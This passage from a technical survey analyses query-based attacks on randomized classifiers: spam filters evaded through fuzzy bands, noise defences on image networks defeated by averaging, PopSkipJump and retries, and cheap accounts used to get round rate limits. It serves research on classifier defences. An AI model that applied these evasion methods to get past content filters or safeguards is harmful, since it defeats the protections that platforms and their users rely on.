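Binary search spends most of its queries near the centre of this band, where the answers are close to coin tosses. Let $\delta$ be the width of the band. At a distance $\tau$ from the centre, the filter blocks with probability $\tfrac12+\tau/\delta$ on one side and $\tfrac12-\tau/\delta$ on the other. To tell the two sides apart, the attacker has to measure the share of blocked answers to within $\tau/\delta$. The standard deviation of that share over $r$ answers is about $1/(2\sqrt r)$. With $r=(\delta/\tau)^2$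 answers, the expected share is therefore two standard deviations from $\tfrac12$, and the attacker identifies the correct side about 98% of the time.

Locating the centre to within a tenth of the band's width therefore takes about 100 answers at the last step alone. A hundredth takes 10,000 and a thousandth takes a million. Binary search at a sharp boundary needs about 4, 7 and 10 queries for the same precision. If $\varepsilon$ is the precision relative to the width, noise raises the count from the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Combining answers from near the centre more cleverly doesn't help, because each carries only about $2.9\,(\tau/\delta)^2$ bits.

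This increase is much steeper than independent flips can produce, but it applies to finding the centre of the band, which a spammer has little reason to look for because a message there passes only half the time. The spammer would rather find the edge beyond which every message passes, and that takes fewer queries. At a depth $\tau$ inside that edge, the filter blocks with probability $\tau/\delta$, and a single block proves that the message is still in the band. About $4\delta/\tau$ queries give a 98% chance of seeing at least one block, so a precision of one hundredth takes about 400 queries instead of 10,000.

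The attacker can also skip the measurement and step past the band. Mixed answers show that a message is inside the band, and moving it further by the band's full width is certain to bring it out on the passing side. In the example, the band runs from $x_1=2$ to $x_1=2.67$ if the spammer leaves the exclamation marks alone. Crossing the whole band costs 4/3, and going from the centre to the edge costs 2/3. The spammer ends at $(2,6)$, which was the second query in the original search by hand. This message always passes, but it costs 4 instead of the 10/3 that a sharp boundary would have allowed.

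A fuzzy band raises the cost of the evading message by no more than the band's width, and only an attacker who wants greater precision than that needs extra queries. The provider can widen the band, but a wider band affects more legitimate mail. Doubling the spammer's cost from 10/3 to 20/3 would require a band that starts at a sum of 8. If the band runs from 8 to 18, a legitimate message with a sum of 10 goes to the spam folder one time in five, and a spam message with a sum of 16 gets through equally often.

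### Noise fixed once per input

Voting works only if each repeat of a query brings a new random draw. If a secret rule fixes the answer for each input, repeating a query gives the attacker no new information, so a single false answer can again send a binary search the wrong way. A provider can apply such a rule without storing any past queries.

The attacker responds by varying the message slightly instead of repeating it. Twenty-three versions that differ in an unimportant word count as different inputs, so the secret rule makes a separate random draw for each. As long as they all lie on the same side of the real boundary, the majority answer is as reliable as it was with 23 repeats. The attacker loses some precision, because the result describes a small neighbourhood instead of a point. A provider could round inputs first, so that all messages in one small cell share the same draw, but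 with 1,000 features each cell has 2,000 others directly beside it, so the attacker still has plenty of variations to use.

A worse flaw of fixed noise is that the spammer can reuse its errors. If the rule flips the label of one input in ten, about one in ten slight variations of the spammer's preferred message is always labeled "legitimate". The spammer needs about ten queries to find one and can then send it to a million people. If the flips were independent for each query, a message that got through once would probably be blocked the next time.

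A provider who wants fixed noise therefore has to keep it close to the boundary. Even there, the blocked half of the band has many small holes where messages get through, and an attacker can look for one closer to their preferred message than the old boundary was.

### What it means to evade a randomized filter

These cases make the MAC hard to apply, because it assumes that a message either passes or doesn't. Nelson and colleagues listed the evasion of randomized classifiers among their open problems and proposed a generalized cost that also counts the probability of failure. In both their paper and Nelson's dissertation, the formula adds to the cost of a message a penalty $\lambda$ times the probability that the message passes. This must be a slip. Such a formula would punish success, and the preferred message, which costs nothing and never gets past a deterministic filter, would come out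 best with a total of zero. The explanation beside the formula makes sense only if the penalty applies to blocked messages:

$$\mathrm{RMAC}=\inf_{x}\bigl\{A(x)+\lambda\,\Pr[\text{the filter blocks }x]\bigr\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is what the spammer loses when the filter blocks a message. For a deterministic filter the formula gives the ordinary MAC, provided that $\lambda$ is at least as large as the MAC. Otherwise the spammer does best to send the original message and accept the loss. (The value that both texts offer as sufficient, $A(x^A)+1$, has the same kind of problem. The preferred message has no cost, so this is just 1, which is too small whenever the MAC is larger. One more than the cost of any message known to pass would do.)

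With $\lambda=10$, the two-feature filter gives 3.33 when its boundary is sharp. The fuzzy band between 12 and 14 raises this to 4, because the spammer's best option is to go all the way through the band. Independent flips at 10% raise the 3.33 to 4.33, since the best message still fails one time in ten. By this measure, neither makes evasion much harder. Fixed flips lower the figure to almost zero.

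The open question is how many queries a near-optimal search takes under this definition if the attacker sees only labels. Nelson and colleagues thought randomized classifiers seemed harder to evade, since each query reveals only limited information about the underlying probabilities, but they knew of no proof. Independent flips are the easy case, because an attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label, which makes any noise-free attack work with modestly more queries. Nelson and colleagues' own examples of randomized classifiers were the fuzzy band and classifiers whose probabilities follow a standard statistical model such as logistic regression.

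### A random choice between two convex classifiers

When the provider switches between two filters at random, what the attacker can find efficiently depends on how often the message has to pass. Suppose each filter has a convex blocked class. The set of messages that both filters block is then also convex, because the intersection of two convex sets is convex. If the attacker only needs a message that passes sometimes, any message outside this set will do, so the earlier method still works. If the provider picks each filter with probability one half, a message that only one filter blocks has less than a one in two million chance of being blocked 21 times in a row. Repeating each query 21 times is therefore enough to keep the total risk of error to 1%, and the attack then takes at most 378,210 queries.

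To get through every time, the attacker needs a message outside both blocked classes. The union of two convex sets is generally not convex, so testing only the corners of the diamond is no longer guaranteed to work. If both filters are linear, however, the messages that pass both form a convex set, and the attacker can use the slower methods for a convex passing class.

Madani (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence*, studied both attack and defence for this open problem. The attack uses active learning, choosing each query based on what earlier answers leave uncertain. In the main application, an intruder impersonates a wireless device and has to match its signal strength as measured by the receiver, while the detector randomizes its decisions. The intruder fits a curve to the answers so far and next tries the transmission power at which the curve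 is most uncertain. The goal is to find a setting that succeeds with a chosen probability rather than always, and this goal suits a randomized detector better than the ordinary MAC does. For the defence, Madani designed a randomization scheme meant to keep the intruder's search uncertain for longer.

### How evenly should a defender randomize?

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked what a provider gains from having two classifiers and how often it should use each. They start from the result that if a provider with a single classifier can efficiently learn a good rule of some type from labelled examples, an attacker can use the same method to learn the provider's rule, with the filter's answers as labels. This holds for any shape of boundary. It is compatible with the finding that reconstructing some convex-inducing classifiers takes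 exponentially many queries, because Vorobeychik and Li only require the copy to agree with the original on nearly all normal inputs. A copy that matches the filter on 99% of ordinary email may still differ from it at the part of the boundary a spammer wants to cross.

With two classifiers, the copy has an unavoidable error. Let $p$ now be the probability that the provider uses the first classifier, and let $\Delta$ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Where they agree, the attacker sees consistent labels and copies them. Where they disagree, the best that a fixed rule can do is to side with the classifier that the provider uses more often, and it is then wrong whenever the provider uses the other. The error is

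$$\Delta\cdot\min(p,\,1-p).$$

It is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals half of $\Delta$. For more than two classifiers, Vorobeychik and Li give only an upper bound on the error.

The provider also cares about its own accuracy. Suppose that the first classifier errs on 5% of inputs and the second on 3%, and that they disagree on 6%. Each percentage point of queries that the provider shifts to the first classifier lowers its accuracy by a constant amount. Each shift also raises the attacker's error by a constant amount up to $p=\tfrac12$, and lowers it beyond that point. Either every shift up to one half is worth making or none is, so the provider should randomize evenly or use only the better classifier. In this example, randomizing evenly is better if the attacker's error has more than a quarter of the total weight in the provider's objective. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising,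 because in other randomized security schemes the best probabilities usually shift gradually towards the stronger option.

They then added actual attacks to the model. A targeted attacker looks for one input that evades a particular classifier. The attack always succeeds if the provider uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$ if it uses the other one. The provider should again randomize evenly between the two classifiers, whatever their accuracy, and the attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. With a disagreement of 6%, the attack succeeds 97% of the time instead of 100%.

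This problem gets worse as the classifiers get more accurate. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $\Delta$ is at most the sum of their error rates. If each errs on 2% of inputs, a targeted attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. To cut the success rate to 75%, the provider would need two classifiers that disagree on half of all inputs, and at least one would then be wrong on a quarter or more. Vorobeychik and Li take this result as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks leaves out too much. The figure of $1-\Delta$ also assumes that evading inputs resemble ordinary ones, which is doubtful for inputs built to fool a similar classifier.

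If the attacks are indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs instead of choosing one, the provider should usually use the more accurate classifier alone instead of randomizing, because such attacks hardly depend on which classifier is in use. Randomizing evenly between the two can still be better if the more accurate classifier is also much easier to manipulate, since randomizing may draw the attacker towards the other one. In the most general version of the model, an uneven split can be best in one case, though Vorobeychik and Li expect the more accurate classifier alone to be best there too in most circumstances.

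They tested the copying part on the Enron emails, a public collection often used in spam research. They split the features into two non-overlapping sets, trained a classifier on each, and chose between the two with equal probability. The attacker trained the same kind of classifier on the answers. Randomization made the copies clearly less accurate, both for naive Bayes (a simple classifier that treats words as independent evidence) and for support vector machines (which separate the classes by the widest possible margin). This advantage shrank as the provider used more training data, presumably because the two classifiers came to agree on most messages, so choosing between them at random changed few answers.

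The attacker in this model is weaker than the one in the previous sections in that it fits a single fixed rule to random examples and never repeats a query. An attacker who sends the same message several times can see whether the classifiers disagree about it. If the provider chooses among the classifiers with equal probability, a message that only one of them passes gets through seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li mention an attacker who finds an input that evades every classifier, which succeeds however the provider randomizes, but they set this case aside because it isn't clear how hard such an input is to find. An attacker who repeats queries can recognize such an input after a few tries, although finding it may still take a long search.

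The theory of randomized classifiers remained limited for years afterwards. In 2023, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* still described two basic questions as unanswered: when randomization helps, and how to find the best sampling probabilities. It offered a theoretical framework for both.

### Randomized linear models

A provider can draw a new classifier from a continuous range for each query, instead of switching between a few. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, did this for support vector machines by adding Gaussian noise to the feature weights. They used convex optimization to choose the noise distribution that makes the weights vary as much as possible while keeping the classifier accurate.

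For a given input, the weighted sum of the features then follows a normal distribution centred on the value that the average weights would give. Because this distribution is symmetric, the more frequent label is always that of the average classifier. An attacker who repeats a query and takes the majority label is therefore querying the average classifier, which is an ordinary linear one. The attacker needs many repeats only where the average sum is close to the threshold relative to the spread of the noise. This region is in effect a fuzzy band again, though its width varies from place to place, and the attacker can step past most of the uncertainty in the same way.

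*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a survey of defences, describes the idea as interesting but the evidence for it as weak. The tests by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the weights an attacker learns differ significantly from the average weights, but not that the attacker fails to learn a good classifier. When the attacker used the copy for evasion, the success rate on some data sets fell only from 80% to 65%. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy that the defence preserves, because if the randomized classifier is nearly always right, so are the labels the attacker gets. They also doubt that the method extends naturally to deep neural networks.

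In tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the defence held up better than constant flips against existing algorithms that compose their own queries, but it was not secure against ordinary learning from random examples. One would expect this because the noise is concentrated near the boundary, where an algorithm that chooses its queries well sends most of them. Random examples mostly fall further away, where the labels are reliable.

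Switching from chosen queries to random examples raises the number an attacker needs considerably, but not without limit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of random examples, learning a linear classifier with $D$ features to an error rate $e$ takes about $D/e$ of them, against about $D\log_2(1/e)$ well-chosen queries under suitable assumptions about the data. For 1,000 features and an error rate of 1%, that is roughly 100,000 against 7,000. Noise near the boundary can remove the advantage of choosing queries, but it can't raise the number much further, because the attacker can still learn from typical inputs. To spoil those labels as well, the provider would have to give wrong answers to typical users. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that a provider may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

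### Noise added to scores

A provider that returns scores can add noise to them and leave the labels correct, which harms its users less. This does little to protect a linear classifier. Suppose the two-feature filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The true scores of $(4,6)$ and $(3,6)$ differ by 3, the weight of the first feature, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the spammer compares $(4,6)$ with $(0,6)$ instead, the true difference is 12 and the noise is the same, so dividing by 4 gives an estimate of the weight with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Longer steps and repeated queries reduce this error further.

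Long steps don't work on a neural network, because its slope changes along the way. Short steps make the differences between answers small compared with the noise, and averaging $n$ answers reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt n$. An attacker who makes the steps ten times shorter therefore needs a hundred times as many queries for the same accuracy.

Noise could matter for attacks that rely on exact scores. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, prove that a polynomial number of exact scores is enough to closely approximate any network with a single hidden layer of a common type. Their algorithm compares the network's slope at different points along a line, calculating each slope from the difference between scores at neighbouring inputs. They suggest that the right kind and amount of noise could conceivably make the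 task provably hard, but they don't prove this.

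## Do randomized neural networks resist query attacks in practice?

Noise should protect a neural network better than a linear classifier, because the attacker can't take steps long enough to outweigh the noise. In one early experiment, noise that lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point cut the average success rate of six attacks from 88% to 10%, but those attacks assumed exact answers. Attacks that allow for noise do much better, and one of them needed only about a quarter more queries when a tenth of the answers were false.

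### Where the noise goes

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features, and the last layer produces a probability for each class. A provider can add noise to the input, the features or the probabilities.

The simplest option is to add noise to the input, which takes one extra line of code. For each query, the provider adds a fresh random number to every pixel value before passing the picture to the network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise typically has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02, or about 3 to 5 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Two papers studied nearly the same version of this method. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) called it Random Noise Defense in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, and Byun, Go and Kim (2021) called it Small Noise Defense in *On the Effectiveness of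 Small Input Noise*.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the features of inner layers instead. In some layers, noise changes the score most for pictures that the network classifies by a wide margin. Adding noise to those layers disturbs the attacker's measurements but rarely changes the label an ordinary user receives.

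Output randomization adds noise to the final probabilities. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, and *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) tested it further. The label changes only if the noise lifts another class above the leading one, so the provider can calculate in advance how often this will happen. However, the formula in both papers mistakenly divides the gap between the two probabilities by the variance of the noise instead of its standard deviation. For a gap of 0.5 and a tolerated error rate of 1%, it allows enough noise for the second class to overtake the leading one 14% of the time.

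### How the two noise sizes set the attacker's error

Let $f(x)$ be the lead of the correct class over the next best one, which an attacker with access to scores wants to push below zero. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ and takes a step of size $\mu$ along it. In the form that Qin and colleagues analyse, each direction contributes

$$g_\mu(x)=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

to the gradient estimate. If the provider adds input noise of size $\nu$ to every query, the contribution becomes

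$$g_{\mu,\nu}(x)=\frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u .$$

Here $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are vectors of independent standard normal numbers. The attacker draws the first and the provider draws the other two.

Over short distances $f$ is roughly linear, so the numerator is close to

$$\mu\,\nabla f\cdot u+\nu\,\nabla f\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term is the signal the attacker wants to measure, with a standard deviation of $\mu\lVert\nabla f\rVert$. The second is the error, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\nu\lVert\nabla f\rVert$. The error is therefore $\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu$ times as large as the signal, however steep the score is. To get an equally good gradient estimate, the attacker must average over about $1+2(\nu/\mu)^2$ times as many directions as without the defence.

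Noise hurts Square Attack and similar searches by reversing some of their decisions to keep or discard a change. In the same linear approximation, and for random normal steps, the share of reversed decisions is $\tfrac1\pi\arctan(\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu)$, which agrees with the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues. For noise of $\nu=0.02$, the two formulas give:

| Attacker's step $\mu$ | Ratio $\nu/\mu$ | Directions needed, relative to no noise | Decisions reversed |
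|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 801 times | 49% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 9 times | 39% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 16% |

The attacker chooses $\mu$, so the provider can't rely on the first row. Curvature limits how far the attacker can usefully raise it. When Qin and colleagues raised $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The best step lies between the two extremes, and a provider who adds more noise pushes the attacker towards steps that are too long.

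Qin and colleagues also prove, without assuming linearity, an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to $(\nu/\mu+\sqrt2/2)^2$. They take this as support for the defence, but the attack may need far fewer queries than the upper bound.

### Results on ImageNet

The table shows how the defences performed on ImageNet. For a tuned attack, the experimenters chose the best step size and number of repeats per query.

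| Defence | Network | Accuracy without and with noise | Attack | Success rate without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 (Byun and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 76.1%, 75.5% | HopSkipJump | 99.6%, 8.4% |
| Input noise, 0.02 (Qin and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 74.9%, 73.0% | NES, tuned | 100%, 75.5% |
| Input noise, 0.02 (Qin and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 74.9%, 73.0% | Square Attack, tuned | 100%, 89.9% |
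| Feature noise (Nguyen and colleagues) | VGG19 | 74.2%, 71.2% | Square Attack | 100%, about 69% |
| Feature noise (Nguyen and colleagues) | DeiT | 82.0%, 80.8% | Square Attack | 100%, about 14% |

Byun and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per picture and changes with a Euclidean length of up to 5. Qin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both allowed 10,000 queries, and Qin and colleagues limited changes to 0.05 per pixel. Nguyen and colleagues report the share of all pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the attack (22.2% for VGG19 and 69.1% for DeiT). The table converts these shares into the attack's success rate among pictures that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

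To test output randomization, Park and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet pictures. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the NES attack's success rate from 100% to 73% without changing the network's accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the success rate to 2%.

Tuning probably explains much of the spread in these results. Input noise of 0.02 stopped one in ten attempts by a tuned Square Attack. The same noise stopped more attempts by some other tuned attacks, one of which succeeded 39% of the time, but an attacker can pick the attack that works best. The results also depend heavily on the network. Square Attack succeeded against feature noise about five times as often on VGG19, an older design, as on DeiT, a transformer.

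Noise works better when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs crafted to fool it. On ImageNet, a tuned Square Attack succeeded 84% of the time against adversarial training alone and 61% of the time when Qin and colleagues added input noise of 0.05. The combination lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 58.2%, and most of that loss came from the adversarial training.

### Averaging over repeated queries

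Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging over repeated queries has only a limited effect, which is true of NES but not of Square Attack.

With a limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging over ten repeats raised the failure rate of NES slightly, from 76% to 78%. Even with ten times the query limit, the rate fell only to 69%. The step size was 0.001 and the noise was 0.02, so the error was 28 times as large as the signal, and ten repeats still left it nine times as large. The right adaptation for NES is therefore a longer step. Repeats are also a less effective use of extra queries than new directions. NES averages over many directions anyway, so new directions reduce the provider's noise as repeats do, and they also reduce the error from sampling too few directions.

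Square Attack decides whether to keep each change from a single comparison, and a bad change kept by mistake stays in the picture. Repeating each query and averaging the answers makes such mistakes less common. With the same limit of 10,000 queries, ten repeats lowered the attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35% to 17%. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With feature noise, VGG19 still classified 58.4% of pictures correctly after 10,000 queries without averaging, but only 23.1% when the attack repeated each query ten times within the same limit. With input noise, the share fell from 27.1% to 3.2%.

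The result of an adaptive test can depend heavily on details of the attack, as it did for output randomization. Khan and colleagues tested this defence against ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates the slope for one pixel at a time. ZOO compares scores at two points only 0.0002 apart and divides the difference by that distance, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each score becomes an error of about 70 in the slope. Averaging over up to 100 repeats didn't help the attack, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the defence withstands adaptive attackers. Two years later, Park and colleagues changed how ZOO uses the slopes to alter the picture, and averaging then worked on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack was less successful at higher noise levels, which Park and colleagues attributed to the limited number of queries they could run.

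Several of these papers also argue that averaging can't fully remove the noise, however many queries the attacker makes. Khan and colleagues point out that the attack uses the logarithm of the probabilities, and the average logarithm of a noisy number differs from the logarithm of its average. An attacker can avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Byun and colleagues similarly note that because a network is nonlinear, its average answer to noisy versions of a picture differs from its answer to the picture itself. Their example is the function $F(x)=x^{\top}x$, where noise of size $\sigma$ on $d$ pixel values raises the average by $d\sigma^2$. For a picture with 150,528 values and $\sigma=0.01$, that is about 15. But the shift is the same for every picture, so it doesn't change the slope, which the attacker wants to know. More generally, the attacker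 doesn't need the noise-free network's answers, because the provider runs the noisy network and repeated queries reveal its average behaviour.

### PopSkipJump

Randomization seemed to weaken label-only attacks the most. On CIFAR-10, input noise of 0.01 reduced HopSkipJump's success rate within 10,000 queries from 89.2% to 22.7%. Byun and colleagues then allowed the attack 200,000 queries. It succeeded 31.0% of the time without repeating queries and 46.6% of the time when it repeated each query 20 times and took the majority label, so it still failed on more than half of the images.

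This protection is weaker than it looks, because the noise is small compared with the allowed change. If the boundary is flat near the picture, only the part of the noise that points straight across it matters. For noise of 0.01 per pixel, that part has a standard deviation of 0.01, however many pixels there are. The noise therefore turns the boundary into a fuzzy band a few hundredths wide. Byun and colleagues allowed changes of length 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, so an attacker can get past the band with very little extra change, and nearly all the evading pictures remain available.

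HopSkipJump has trouble finding them because it probes the boundary with extremely small steps. Let $\beta$ be the typical size of a probing step in the direction straight across. For a flat boundary, input noise of size $\sigma$ then multiplies the number of queries that a gradient estimate needs by

$$1+\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2 .$$

HopSkipJump's standard settings on CIFAR-10 give a $\beta$ of about 0.000006 at a distance of 1 from the original picture. With $\sigma=0.01$, the factor is almost three million, so 20 repeats make little difference.

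*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to noisy answers. It replaces the ordinary binary search with one that tolerates noise and also estimates how unreliable the answers are around the boundary. It uses this estimate to calculate how many random directions it needs for a gradient as accurate as HopSkipJump's on a noise-free network. It also takes much longer probing steps, about 1,700 times as long on CIFAR-10, which hardly affects the results when there is no noise. In the example above, $\beta$ rises to 0.01 and the factor falls from three million to two.

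They first tested the attack on 500 MNIST pictures, against a provider that replaced a fixed share of the labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the median number of queries and, in brackets, the median distance from the original picture to the boundary in the direction the attack found, relative to HopSkipJump's distance without noise.

| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with three votes | PopSkipJump |
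|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,844 (1.0) | 38,532 (1.0) | 14,270 (1.0) |
| 5% | 13,333 (3.5) | 42,009 (1.2) | 17,856 (1.0) |
| 10% | 13,108 (6.0) | 40,813 (2.2) | 17,931 (1.1) |

When 10% of labels were wrong, HopSkipJump's adversarial examples ended up six times as far from the original input as they did without noise. PopSkipJump's were almost as close as without noise, but the attack needed 26% more queries. That total was 40% more than HopSkipJump needed without noise.

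The theory predicts an increase of about this size. Flipping labels with probability $p$ multiplies the useful part of a label-based gradient estimate by $1-2p$ and leaves its random error about the same, so the attacker needs $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many directions. The predicted increase is 1.23 times at 5% and 1.56 times at 10%, while the measured increases for PopSkipJump were 1.25 and 1.26. The second is lower than predicted, probably because a random wrong label usually still names some class other than the original one. The attack uses only whether the label is the original class, so fewer than 10% of the answers it relies on are false.

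This increase is far smaller than that from repeating every query until one label is clearly ahead, which takes 8.8 answers on average when 10% of labels are flipped. It is even below 1.9, the information-theoretic minimum factor for a search that gets a full bit from every answer when there is no noise. Gradient estimation gets much less than a bit from each answer even without noise. It already needs to average over thousands of random directions, and a few false labels add little to that randomness.

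Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried three published defences: input noise, random cropping and resizing of the picture, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump got about as close to the original picture as HopSkipJump did on the undefended network. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. This is true of the distance, but PopSkipJump makes more queries in each round to reach it, and may need a million at high noise levels. The extra queries help a provider who wants to exhaust the attacker's budget. It is unclear whether the network is still accurate enough for ordinary users at such noise levels.

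Noise also does little against an attacker who gets the gradient from other models. Byun and colleagues tested an attack that takes its directions from substitute models and uses queries only to refine them, and found that input noise alone could not stop it. When they combined the noise with adversarial training, the attack's success rate within 20,000 queries fell from 100% to 42.4%.

### Trying again

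Fresh noise for every query also gives the attacker something that a deterministic classifier never does, which is a second chance with the same picture. If a picture gets through with probability $q$ per attempt, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

For $q=5\%$, 14 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 45 give a 90% chance. For $q=1\%$, the numbers are 69 and 230. An attacker who needs to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter only once can therefore stop the search early, at a picture that the filter still blocks most of the time.

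Some attackers may get a wrong label just by resubmitting an unaltered picture, without searching for an adversarial change. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Byun and colleagues, noise of 0.01 changed the label of unaltered pictures in 2.1% of queries. The pictures whose labels changed probably lay close to the decision boundary, so repeating queries would help attackers much less with most other pictures.

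Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They measured it for randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the majority label. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture through the network and calculated how often repeated attempts would produce at least one error. They compared this with a version that used the same noise for every query. As the number of attempts grew, the fixed version's accuracy stayed constant and the randomized version's fell below it, even with 100 copies per answer, the number the defence's inventors used.

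Using the same noise every time makes retries useless, but it also makes the network deterministic, so HopSkipJump and similar attacks work as well on it as on any other deterministic network. Lucas and colleagues accept earlier findings that randomness makes query attacks harder, but they claim it adds little against an attacker who can read the network's inner workings. The evidence for this claim is mixed. One defence they tested adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. Under attack, the fully random version classified 88% of pictures correctly, compared with 83% for a version that alternated between two noise patterns and 67% for one that always used the same noise. Removing the randomness left most of the protection in place but lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points.

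Many evaluations define an attack's success in a way that excludes retries. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network's average answer to the final picture is wrong. A picture that gets through one time in five therefore counts as a failure, although eleven attempts would give the attacker a 91% chance. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Truong and colleagues define security through a game in which the attacker may submit only one evading version of each original. They wanted to prevent attackers from inflating their success rate with near-copies of the same picture, but the rule also excludes retries. These success rates understate the risk to a filter that a picture has to pass only once. They are more suitable where failed attempts have consequences for the attacker, for example because the provider closes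 accounts that keep uploading forbidden pictures.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A provider can also mislead attackers without randomness. In 2022, Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which adjusts the scores to lead the attacker in the wrong direction without changing the top label. For example, a change that reduces the lead of the correct class may appear to increase it. An attacker who follows the scores then moves away from the boundary. Because the distortion is systematic, averaging over repeated queries doesn't remove it.

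Returning misleading scores works well against attacks that rely on scores and doesn't reduce accuracy, but an attacker can use only the labels, which the defence doesn't change. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with SignFlip, a label-only attack. Without any defence, a ResNet-50 network classified 20.5% of pictures correctly after the attack. With misleading scores, the share was 20.4%. Input noise raised it to 85.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about four percentage points.

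Misleading scores can therefore protect a provider no better than returning only labels, which may no longer offer much protection. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a label-only attack called RayS was more effective than the score-based attacks they tried, even against networks with defences.

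## What do rate limits, prices and account bans cost an attacker?

Noise makes an attack longer, but that only helps the provider if queries cost the attacker something. A cap on queries per account makes them cost time. If an attack takes $Q$ queries, each account can send $R$ a day and the attacker has $k$ accounts, the attack lasts

$$T=\frac{Q}{R\,k}$$

days. Take the 18,010 queries that are enough against any filter with 1,000 features and a convex blocked class. With a limit of 1,000 a day, one account needs 18 days (and ten more queries on the nineteenth), while 19 accounts need less than one day.

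An attacker can split the queries among several accounts even if each query depends on the previous answer, because one program can collect the answers and choose which account sends the next query. Response time then limits the speed of the attack. At one second per answer, 18,010 queries sent one after another take about five hours.

Chen and colleagues, who study learning neural networks from exact scores, suggest that a provider could use lower bounds on the number of queries needed for learning to decide how many to allow each user. For the filter with 1,000 features, the lower bound is 1,001, so a provider might allow each user 1,000 queries in total. An attacker with two accounts could then make 2,000 queries.

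### Paying for each query

The 18,010 queries cost $43 at the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues used, $0.0024 per query, and $1.80 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. Even at $0.024 per query, ten times the higher price, the attack would cost $432. For a spammer who then sends the message to a million people, that is less than a twentieth of a cent per recipient.

Providers can raise the price only a little, because honest customers pay it too. A customer who sorts a million pictures at $0.0024 each pays 55 times as much as the attacker. Spam filters and upload filters usually charge nothing for a message or a picture, so the attacker pays only for accounts.

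### The price of an account

An attacker who reaches a rate limit can buy another account, so the limit offers little protection if accounts are cheap. If an account costs $a$ and allows $R$ queries a day, an attacker who uses it up to its limit for $T$ days pays $a/(RT)$ per query. For example, if an account costs ten cents, allows 1,000 queries a day and is used for a single day, each query costs $0.0001.

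Many platforms try to raise that price by sending a code to the user's phone, which is meant to tie each account to a real number. Sellers offer to receive these codes on throwaway numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the sellers' daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), a verification cost $0.08 on average for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number, were more expensive. The researchers used a year of data from four sellers, whose numbers typically cost less than 30 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier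 to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

The table compares the two kinds of cost, assuming a limit of 1,000 queries a day and a price of ten cents per account. The figures for RayS and HopSkipJump are medians that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on an ImageNet classifier.

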